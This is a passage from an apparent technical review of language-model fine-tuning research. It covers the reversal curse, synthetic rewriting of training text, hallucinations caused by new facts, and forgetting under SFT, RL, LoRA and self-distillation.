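These results assume that the numbers inside the network can become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. To prove what transformers can do, Merrill and Sabharwal also idealise attention, so that each head gives equal weight to a few positions and none to the rest, and slightly change how the network rescales its activations. Most importantly, they prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training may still fail to find them.

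Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters but does not add layers. According to the theory, demonstrations that contain only answers therefore cannot teach a model to follow the ball through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, but demonstrations with written steps can, at least in principle.

This limit does not explain the earlier failures, because in each case the model could have represented a better solution than the one it learned. Fixed-depth circuits can multiply whole numbers of any length, so the theory does not rule out long multiplication even without written steps. GPT-3 also failed when it did write the steps, although the theory places the fewest limits on models that do so. Yao and colleagues' model managed two lookups for familiar pairs of relations, so it had enough layers for them.

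### When do short demonstrations teach a rule that lasts?

Takanami and Pehlevan study a task simple enough that they can calculate when a model will continue correctly past the length of its demonstrations. The task is to find the D unknown weights of a linear formula from L noisy examples. The teacher starts with all the weights at zero and improves them with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate to reduce its error. Each demonstration consists of K such steps. The student learns to predict the next estimate from the current one, then applies the rule it has learned to new problems for any number of steps.

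With M training problems, the student learns the teacher's rule exactly if

M(K − 1) / D > max(1, D/L)

The condition holds because the student has D² numbers to learn and each useful teacher step provides D equations. The first step isn't useful because it starts from zero and so contains no information about how to use the current estimate. If D is 96 and each problem has at least 96 examples, two-step demonstrations require more than 96 problems, and five-step demonstrations require more than 24. With only 48 examples per problem, both thresholds double.

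Once the condition holds, the student can continue well past K steps. Short demonstrations can therefore teach a rule that works at greater lengths, and longer demonstrations can replace some of the variety in problems. But extra steps help only if they expose the student to situations it hasn't already seen.

If there is too little data, longer reasoning can make the answer worse. Part of the student's estimate then follows a rule of the form

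zₜ₊₁ = r·zₜ + c

where z is the unwanted part of the estimate, c is what each step adds to it, and r is how much of it carries over. If r is 1, the unwanted part grows steadily and reaches 100c after 100 steps. If r is 1.1, it reaches about 138,000c. A student can look almost equally good over a few steps in both cases and behave very differently later on.

When each problem has fewer examples than unknowns, adding demonstrations can at first make the student's errors grow explosively instead of steadily, because the student has begun to use its current estimate but has not yet learned to use it correctly. With more data, the errors stop growing and the student learns the teacher's rule.

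Takanami and Pehlevan suggest that this may explain the dip and recovery that Ren and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned models on long chains of thought. The parallel is loose, because Ren and colleagues followed one model through repeated passes over the same data, while the theory compares fully trained students that had different amounts of data.

The exact results also assume a very simple student, a teacher that makes no mistakes, and the limit in which D, L and M are all very large. The student has a single layer of linear attention, with most of its parameters fixed in advance, and its input includes the current estimate and the examples but not its earlier steps. In experiments with D = 32, the researchers trained all the attention parameters, including those of a model with the softmax attention that language models use. Long reasoning was again stable with enough data and worst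 at intermediate amounts, although the softmax model did not show two clearly separate kinds of error growth.

Gradient descent is also unusually easy to learn, because the same rule applies at every step and the model only needs to remember the current estimate. In long multiplication, a model has to keep track of which digits it has already used and where each partial product belongs, and there is more to track as the numbers get longer.

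## Can a fine-tuned model use the new facts it was trained on?

A model has to recall facts before it can combine them, and a fine-tuned model can recall a new fact when asked one question but fail to recall it when asked another. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on an invented sentence, "Teodora Quill founded the Marrowby Observatory." The model could use this fact in four ways.

| Use | Example |
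|---|---|
| Reciting it | Completing "Teodora Quill founded the" |
| Answering a reworded question | "Which institution did Quill establish?" |
| Reversing it | "Who founded the Marrowby Observatory?" |
| Drawing a conclusion from two facts | "On which island is the observatory that Quill founded?", after training on a second sentence that places it on the island of Sunnet |

The SFT loss directly rewards reciting the new facts. The model can usually answer reworded questions about a fact if it has seen that fact in enough different phrasings. Even then, it tends to fail when the question reverses the fact, unless the training data include the reverse order. It is also unreliable at drawing conclusions from two facts.

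### A fact that works in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned purely pretrained GPT-3 models on descriptions of invented celebrities. One set of 30 facts put the name first, as in the sentence about Quill, and another set of 30 put the description first. Each of these facts appeared in 30 phrasings that all kept the same order. A third set gave its facts in both orders, so the models had a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed.

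When new questions kept the trained order, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, produced the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. The description score was lower partly because descriptions are harder to match word for word. In the opposite order, the model scored 0.1% and 0.0%, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Changing the model size, using a Llama model or training on 40,000 examples did not improve the results.

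Training on the 30 phrasings therefore let the models answer many reworded questions but did not help them reverse the facts. They could handle the logic, since they could reverse a fact given in the prompt.

The loss offers a simple explanation. Training on the sentence about Quill raises

p(Marrowby Observatory | Teodora Quill founded the)

but answering "Who founded the Marrowby Observatory?" depends on

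p(Teodora Quill | the Marrowby Observatory was founded by)

The loss for that sentence does not include the second probability. A system with consistent beliefs could work it out from the first, but SFT does not require a network's probabilities to be consistent across word orders.

Berglund and colleagues suspected that the same thing happens in pretraining. GPT-4 could name 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities. When given those parents and asked for the famous child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about individuals, but pretrained Llama models showed the same asymmetry.

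Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more pretraining text does not solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that they may appear in only one order among trillions of tokens. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversal tasks.

### What a model needs in order to reverse a fact

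Gemma-3 4B, a newer model, has the same weakness. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that it scored close to 0% on reversals after ordinary next-token training, even though many other facts in its training data appeared in both directions.

They then tried training examples that contain the sentence twice, first with some words blanked out and then in full. Only the full copy counts towards the loss. If the blank covers "Teodora Quill", the model reads about the Marrowby Observatory before it has to produce the founder's name. Gemma trained this way answered correctly for 45.0% of reversed facts about invented celebrities and 16.7% of reversed comparisons between made-up things.

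When the blanks never covered the name that comes first in the sentence, accuracy dropped to zero. The model could then copy "Teodora Quill" from the first version of the sentence, so it never practised recalling her name from the observatory. This is strong evidence that the lack of practice causes the failure. The comparison with ordinary training is less clean, because ordinary training used the pretrained version of Gemma and training with blanks used the instruction-tuned version.

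Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not tell such pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. A fact and its reverse might still be linked in a nonlinear way that the classifier could not detect.

A result in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) complicates the explanation from the loss. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on facts about 100 invented married couples and added sentences that contain no new information. In the Quill example, these would be "The founder of the observatory that Teodora Quill founded is Teodora Quill" and "The name of the Marrowby Observatory is the Marrowby Observatory." Such training would never require the model to produce Quill's name after reading the observatory's.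 The fine-tuned model still answered about half of the reversed questions about the couples, compared with almost none after training on the plain facts alone.

Their explanation is that gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. They prove for a one-layer model that, once such sentences are in the data, the simplest set of parameters that fits them also stores the reverse. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites, which real models do only roughly.

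A model can therefore learn a fact in one direction and use it in the other without direct practice, and the loss alone cannot explain why this normally doesn't happen. The method is fragile, though. The model reversed nearly every fact when names were one token long but only 10% when they were three tokens long, and nobody has explained why. The wording mattered too, since "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" had an effect but "The name of Alice is Alice" did not. The model also learned a shortcut of repeating the name in the question, which would lead it to answer "the Marrowby Observatory" when asked who founded the observatory.

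### The same facts in the prompt

Berglund and colleagues had noticed that models can reverse a fact when it is given in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) systematically compared prompting with fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then checked which of several possible answers the model assigned the highest probability.

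On the original study's invented celebrities, the model handled reversals almost perfectly when the whole training set was in its prompt, but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. Random guessing among the four options would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always favored names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question. Its low score was therefore partly due to a strong bias toward certain answers, in addition to the missing knowledge.

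The gap was smaller in a richer test. The researchers took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on reversals, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported the same answer. For example, if a model has read that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings are further evidence that eagles are birds.

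The pattern was similar when the model had to draw a conclusion from two facts. Fine-tuning on the facts produced some correct conclusions, but putting the facts in the prompt produced more. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model may have relied on loose association, which is enough for "all X are Y, all Y are Z" but misleads on most other forms of argument. Writing down an intermediate step helped a lot in the experiments on combining skills, but this test did not allow it in either condition, so its absence cannot explain the difference.

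To narrow the gap, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model do the reasoning before fine-tuning. It reworded and reversed individual sentences, then read the whole training set and wrote out what followed from each document. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences often worked as well as putting the facts in the prompt, or better. For the Quill example, the training set would now include "The Marrowby Observatory was founded by Teodora Quill" and "Quill founded an observatory on Sunnet." The fine-tuned model would no longer have to reverse or combine facts itself, because the results would already be in its training data.

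The model struggled under every method to work out something's other properties when the training data gave only the larger category it belonged to. This happened even when the documents were in its prompt, which involves no training, so too few phrasings or the wrong loss cannot fully explain the failure. The study tested only one model, and the study's invented words made reasoning in the prompt harder, so the prompt's advantage may be larger with ordinary names.

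### Rewriting a fact hundreds of times

Writing out every consequence by hand is impractical for a large body of text. In the experiment on 265 articles and short books, Yang automated it with a method called EntiGraph. GPT-4 lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then describes how the document relates pairs and triples of them. A document with 30 such entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples to describe. For Quill and Sunnet, GPT-4 would write a passage that states the conclusion directly, even if the original mentions them in separate chapters.

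Training on the original 1.3 million tokens alone left Llama 3 8B less accurate than its starting 39.5%. Training on repeated paraphrases of the text helped, but accuracy rose much more slowly than with EntiGraph, which had brought the model to 56.2%. Without any of this training, the model scored 60.4% when a search system put relevant passages into its prompt. Training on EntiGraph's synthetic text therefore gave about 80% of the improvement that search did, and combining the two raised accuracy to 62.6%.

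GPT-4 might have added knowledge that wasn't in the documents. To check, Yang replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the student model. Accuracy was lower but increased with the amount of text at the same rate, so most of the benefit probably came from restating the documents in varied ways.

Yang also derived a formula for this growth from a simple model of learning, in which the student memorises every stated link between two entities and never infers one:

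accuracy ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

p is the share of links that the source states, and C depends on how many more can be reached by chaining stated links. After t synthetic passages, the student has missed a link of type k with probability (1 − aₖ)ᵗ, where μₖ is the share of links that are of that type. The student learns easy links quickly and rare ones slowly, so accuracy rises fast, then more gradually, and finally levels off. The formula fits the results well, but it is flexible enough to fit many other curves.

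A later paper, *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested which kinds of rewriting keep helping. It trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same collection, using four existing methods with up to 700 million tokens. All four levelled off below the accuracy of retrieval (looking up passages and adding them to the prompt). An equal mix of synthetic documents and synthetic questions with explained answers kept improving and reached 67.0%, compared with about 65% for retrieval. Focusing each document on a particular question improved the result further, apparently because ordinary paraphrases vary the style but repeat the same topics.

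Training on questions about an unrelated set of medical records also helped the model answer questions about the stories. The model cannot have learned the plots from those questions, so it must have failed earlier partly because it couldn't recall facts when asked. Training on questions about the stories themselves helped more, which means the model also learned content from them.

Han and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-14B needs 102 times as much synthetic text as original text to match retrieval, and that the smaller Qwen3-1.7B needs 813 times as much. Both figures are extrapolations, because they measured these models only up to 88 million tokens, roughly 50 times the original text.

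*SPA* (2026) tested an earlier method that wrote only five synthetic samples per passage. Accuracy was 58.2% with five samples and higher with more. *KItCAT* (2026) instead corrupts parts of the input during training. On a set of facts about companies, this reached 27.6%, about the same as training on ten times as many paraphrases (27.4%), with 15.2% of the computation. Combining corruption with paraphrasing worked best. Corruption adds no information, so paraphrasing probably helps partly by stopping the model from depending on exact wording.

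### New facts and false answers

Teaching a model new facts can also make it wrong about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and short questions about real people, places and works. They first asked the model each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown.

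The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. As it went on to learn the rest, accuracy fell. The researchers summarised the pattern as

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all the known ones brings accuracy to about 40.6%, and learning the unknown ones as well takes it down to 36.4%.

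The effect is clearer when the model is trained on a single type of fact. The table gives accuracy in percent on all test questions and on those the model reliably answered before fine-tuning. None of the test questions appeared in training.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best stopping point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
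|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through facts it didn't know, the model got almost half of the facts it had known best wrong. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the damage. The best training set consisted of facts the model partly knew, which suggests that fine-tuning is good at making shaky knowledge reliable.

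Gekhman and colleagues take the slow learning as support for the view that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining. However, each fact appeared in only one question-and-answer pair. Given the later work on synthetic text, the lack of varied phrasings may explain some of the difficulty.

It is less clear why learning about Quill should make a model wrong about someone else. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings from follow-up work. First, newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts, so the model might name the Marrowby Observatory when asked what another astronomer founded. Second, when a model can't answer a question, it imitates the answers it learned for unknown facts in training. Either effect would increase the number of false answers, and both may contribute.

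*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a controlled setting. The model started giving overconfident wrong answers as soon as it began to acquire facts. When the researchers later fine-tuned it on facts about new people, it quickly lost accuracy on the old facts and learned the new ones slowly. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly helped.

Yang's experiment suggests that training on varied text may reduce false answers, at least about the new material. After further instruction tuning, both students wrote summaries of the articles from memory. When Yang asked for longer summaries, the student trained on EntiGraph text added many relevant claims and few false ones, while the student trained on the original articles added mostly false ones. This does not contradict the result from Gekhman and colleagues, because they counted errors about facts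 the model already knew, while Yang counted errors about the new documents.

### More knowledge, less reasoning?

Adding knowledge could also affect how a model reasons with it. In their survey, Yu and colleagues claim that SFT mainly adds task knowledge, possibly at the expense of reasoning, a claim they take from *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025). That study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical problems and a mathematical version of the same model on mathematics, then had GPT-4o split the answers into steps and scored them in two ways.

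The knowledge index is the share of steps whose factual content agrees with medical textbooks. SFT raised it from 49.7 to 63.4. Information gain measures how much each step helps towards the correct answer. After every step, an untrained Qwen model calculates the perplexity of that answer, which is lower when the answer looks more likely. The score is the average fall in perplexity over t steps:

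gain = (1/t) Σᵢ (PPLᵢ₋₁ − PPLᵢ)

SFT lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 in medicine and from 0.13 to 0.09 in mathematics, an average drop of about 37%.

This is weak evidence that the model reasons less well. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, which leaves

gain = (PPL₀ − PPLₜ) / t

The score therefore depends only on the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps. A model that reaches the same certainty in twice as many steps gets half the score. In medicine, taking about 1.8 times as many steps would explain the entire drop, and the study finds that SFT adds redundant steps. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 40.5% to 51.9%. The results fit a model that has become wordier at least as well as one that has become worse at reasoning.

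The study also finds that skill at reasoning does not make up for missing knowledge. After the same medical SFT, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52.8% on five medical tests, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 38.1%. The paper attributes the gap to the distilled model's earlier training on R1's mathematics and code. But that model was built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which may already have had less medical knowledge than Qwen2.5-7B.

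The choice of loss creates a more direct conflict. Multiplying each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token improved SFT on short mathematical solutions, but Yu and colleagues warn that such methods also suppress new facts. If the model gives "Marrowby" a probability of 0.0001 after "Teodora Quill founded the", ordinary SFT raises its logit with a strength of 0.9999. With the weighted loss, the strength is only about 0.0001, so the model would hardly learn the fact.

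## What does a model lose when it is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing skills, much as learning new facts can make it wrong about facts it already knew. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on chemistry questions with answers written by GPT-4o. The model's accuracy on new chemistry questions rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 74.3% to 35.3%.

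Researchers call such losses forgetting. They tend to be smaller when training keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before, which is easier if the model trains on text it generated. A model retains some of what it seems to forget.

### Erased or only unexpressed

A model uses the same parameters for every task. SFT changes them to make the demonstrations more likely, and the loss does not penalise side effects on other prompts. Unfamiliar text tends to cause larger side effects, because training pushes harder on a token when the model gives it a lower probability. If a model almost never opens an answer with "Step 1" and every chemistry demonstration does, training has to change the model a lot, and it may then open recipes and poems the same way.

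An ability is erased if the parameters can no longer support it. It is unexpressed if they still can, but the model now responds in a way that doesn't use it. One example is the small network that could count *a*'s again after researchers pruned a few neurons. Either can cause the same drop in a benchmark score. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Countdown number puzzles. Before training, the model's answers to ordinary chat requests won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's, and afterwards they won 0.0%. The model had probably begun to answer everything like a puzzle, since two passes through a set of puzzles are unlikely to have erased its ability to write a letter.

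One way to test whether fine-tuning erased an ability is to retrain the model briefly on material that doesn't teach that ability and see whether it returns. A good control is a model that never had the ability. If the first model improves much faster than the control under the same retraining, some of the ability must have survived fine-tuning.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues came close to this test. After SFT, they gave the model general-purpose prompts and used on-policy distillation to pull its answers back towards the original model's. SFT on tool use (choosing the right software command for a request) had lowered the average score on six older benchmarks by 9.5 points, and this retraining restored 7.7 of them. It restored 6.8 of the 12.1 points lost after SFT on chemistry and 2.4 of the 5.3 lost after SFT on medical questions. The retraining hardly changed scores on the new tasks.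 Much of the lost performance was therefore easy to recover, but the original model was the teacher, so the retraining may have taught some of it again, and there was no control model.

### How far the outputs move

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied what determines how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, dozens of times each with SFT and RL, under different settings. As the model improved at its new task, its scores on six unrelated benchmarks fell with SFT but hardly changed with RL. In chemistry, SFT's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old abilities was no better for models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

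The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to new-task prompts had moved from the base model's. The researchers measured this with KL divergence, which is large when the fine-tuned model gives little probability to answers that the base model would often have written:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y|x) · ln( p₀(y|x) / p(y|x) )

Here p₀ is the base model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and p is the fine-tuned model's. The sum runs over all answers and is then averaged over the new task's prompts. The result is zero if the two models agree. If the base model splits evenly between two answers, the result is 0.51 when the fine-tuned model splits 90 to 10, and 1.61 when it splits 99 to 1.

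Testing this only on language models would have taken too much compute, so the researchers also used a tiny three-layer network. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any digit of the same parity counted as a correct label, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

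One version of SFT always labeled even digits 0 and odd digits 1, while RL rewarded any digit of the correct parity. Suppose the network sees a picture of an even digit and starts out giving each of the five even digits a probability of 20%. It is already always right, but SFT still pushes it towards 0. Once it gives 0 a probability of 96% and the other four 1% each, the KL divergence is 2.1, but the network is no more accurate.

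Across hundreds of runs, SFT and RL fell on the same curve relating forgetting to KL divergence. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the parameters changed. The researchers then calculated, for each picture, the label probabilities that were closest to the network's own while being fully correct. SFT on labels drawn from these probabilities caused even less forgetting than RL. In this experiment, forgetting came from training on demonstrations far from what the model already tended to output, and was not an inevitable result of the SFT loss.

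For the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation. Format alone probably doesn't explain their losses. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, an RL-trained model's activations were very similar to the base model's (0.94, where 1 means identical), while those of an equally accurate SFT model were much less similar (0.56). The researchers say they don't know why a large shift on the new task disrupts older abilities.

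The researchers do explain why RL shifts a model less. Suppose a model solves a type of problem with method A in 40% of attempts and method B in 10%, and fails in the other half. Keeping only its correct attempts gives 80% A and 20% B. They prove that this mix is closer to the original model than any other mix that is always correct. Its distance from the original is 0.7, compared with 2.3 for always using B, as a set of demonstrations might require. The proof measures distance as KL divergence in the opposite direction, with the new model's probabilities first. That direction predicted forgetting slightly less well in the digit experiment.

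### Text from the current model

Chen and colleagues credit on-policy data. They trained instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time, using either RL or SFT on correct answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tests, which included mathematics and safety. A negative loss is an improvement.

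| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
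| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, but removing it made little difference to forgetting in most cases. A simpler RL algorithm that doesn't compare answers with their group's average learned less on most tasks but still caused little forgetting. The low forgetting therefore probably comes from the source of the training text.

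However, training on the model's own text was not enough to prevent forgetting. Each model wrote five answers per problem before training and was then fine-tuned for two passes on the correct ones. After this training on general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct lost 14.0 points on the other tests, compared with 11.9 after training on the larger model's answers. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of every pass, it matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

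This is hard to reconcile with the proof in *RL's Razor*, since a model's own correct answers should be the closest possible target. Perhaps five samples per problem represent the model's output distribution poorly, and repeating them makes it assign too much probability to those texts. The smaller models also trained at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate for OLMo 2. A lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model learned less, even with more passes over the data.

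Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52. In two small models, RL always had the lowest KL divergence and the least forgetting. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL divergence caused more forgetting in only two of six comparisons. The correlation may understate the link, because it pools tasks with very different KL values and uses 100 examples per estimate.

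Their simulation, which represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves, shows when RL's advantage should disappear. When the model was a single curve that had to move from the old knowledge to the new task, RL lost slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT. When the model had a separate curve for the new task, RL could move that curve and leave the old one almost intact, while SFT stretched the new curve and then drew probability away from the old one. RL also began to forget when the new task was very far from anything the model already did.

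### Seven tasks in sequence

Developers often train a model on one task after another, which gives forgetting more chances to build up. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which handles text and images, on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on the first task, school science, had dropped from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with RL. On the general benchmark MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 47.5%, the SFT model 30.6% and the RL model 48.3%. SFT on all seven tasks at once also lowered the MMLU-Pro score, to 33.2%, so training in sequence was not the main cause of that drop.

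RL caused less forgetting than SFT, but it also led to less learning on some tasks. On questions about medical images, SFT raised accuracy from 21.8% to 62.2%, while RL raised it only to 41.3%. A model trained with another RL algorithm, ReMax, ended with the same average accuracy as the SFT model and lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro, so RL does not always prevent forgetting. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as RL's, which could account for some of the difference in forgetting.

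Lai and colleagues attribute RL's lower forgetting to selective updates. When all of a model's answers to a question earn the same reward, RL doesn't change the model, while SFT still pushes it towards the demonstration. This difference is large for questions the model always fails, but almost disappears for questions it has mastered, because the SFT push is tiny there too. If this explanation is right, leaving the always-failed questions out of RL should make little difference to forgetting. When the researchers left them out, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, though some of those questions might have become solvable later in training and started producing updates.

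The three explanations are mostly compatible. A model that trains on its own current attempts isn't pushed towards answers it never gives, so its outputs change less. The digit experiment suggests that the training data doesn't have to come from the current model if it is close enough to the model's usual outputs. Chen and colleagues also found, as did Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, that SFT on text from RL caused little or no more forgetting than RL itself.

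### Changing fewer parameters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how training can change the model. It freezes each selected parameter matrix W and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γAB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A has 4,096 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 4,096 columns. Here r is the rank, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers per matrix instead of 16.8 million.

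*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the pretrained model Llama-2-7B. After training on programming examples, the model solved 49.7% of the problems on a coding benchmark with full fine-tuning, 41.7% with LoRA at rank 64, and 35.8% with LoRA at rank 16. On three tests of common sense and school science, the fully fine-tuned model scored 41.4% and the rank-64 model 50.9%. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

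Later tests support a limited version of this result. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning even when both fit the new task equally well, but can forget more at a high learning rate. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), the model still lost a substantial part of its earlier skill with ordinary LoRA. Penalizing changes that matter for that skill saved about four points, but stronger penalties slowed or reduced new learning.

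### Changing the demonstrations or the loss

Another approach is to put the demonstrations into the model's own words. Yu and colleagues describe methods that train on the model's own correct answers and have it rewrite the reference solution where it fails. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested a similar idea on tool use. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right command for 42% of requests without help and for all of them with a demonstration in its prompt. The KL divergence between its outputs and the base model's was 0.68 with the demonstration in the prompt, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. SFT on the answers the model wrote with a demonstration in its prompt worked better than SFT on the original demonstrations. This approach requires an extra round of writing, and the model has to understand a demonstration to restate it.

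Wu and colleagues reweight tokens by their probability, which weakens the push towards unfamiliar tokens and needs no new text. The next table compares this method with others on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average on six older benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
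| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then retraining towards the original | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SFT with reweighted tokens | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Reweighting reduced forgetting on all three tasks. In chemistry it also reduced new learning by 11 points, probably because the method doesn't distinguish unfamiliar phrases from unfamiliar facts.

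### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation gave the best results in the table. The same model acts as a student, which is given only the question and writes an answer, and as a teacher, which is also given a demonstration. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's at each point in the student's answer. The teacher uses a running average of the model's recent parameters, so the teacher's answers stay close to what the student would write.

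When Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained one model on the three tasks in sequence, it kept each skill while learning the next. The method also worked for teaching facts. After training on articles about natural disasters in 2025, the model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries had needed aid that year, compared with 80% after SFT.

Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT and needed 2.5 times the computation. Its results also depend on how well the model can learn from an example in its prompt. In chemistry, it scored below SFT with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points above SFT with seven billion parameters and seven points above with 14 billion. Turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning was hard with self-distillation, but is easy with SFT.

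Models that already reason at length can lose part of that ability. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five reasoning models on mathematics, with each model as its own teacher and a full solution in the teacher's prompt. All five got worse on three sets of competition problems, by 0.8 to 6.4 points on average. Qwen3-1.7B fell the most, from 37.2% to 30.8%. With the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher, its score rose to 39.2% when the teacher's prompt left out the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the prompt included them.

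A teacher model's predictions become more confident when it is shown the solution. In Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the typical share of positions where the teacher gave no next token a probability above 25% fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% once it saw the solution. Its scores then discouraged words such as "wait" that the same kind of training without the solution had encouraged. The student models wrote shorter answers, with fewer checks and changes of approach. They did as well as before or better when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, and fell behind mainly when they could reason for longer.

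Olmo-3-7B-Think appears in both studies. In the first, it gained 12.5 points on medical questions, whereas SFT on the same data lowered its score by 7.7 points. In the second, it lost 0.8 points on competition mathematics. The six older benchmarks that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used to measure forgetting do not include competition mathematics, so they could miss this kind of loss.
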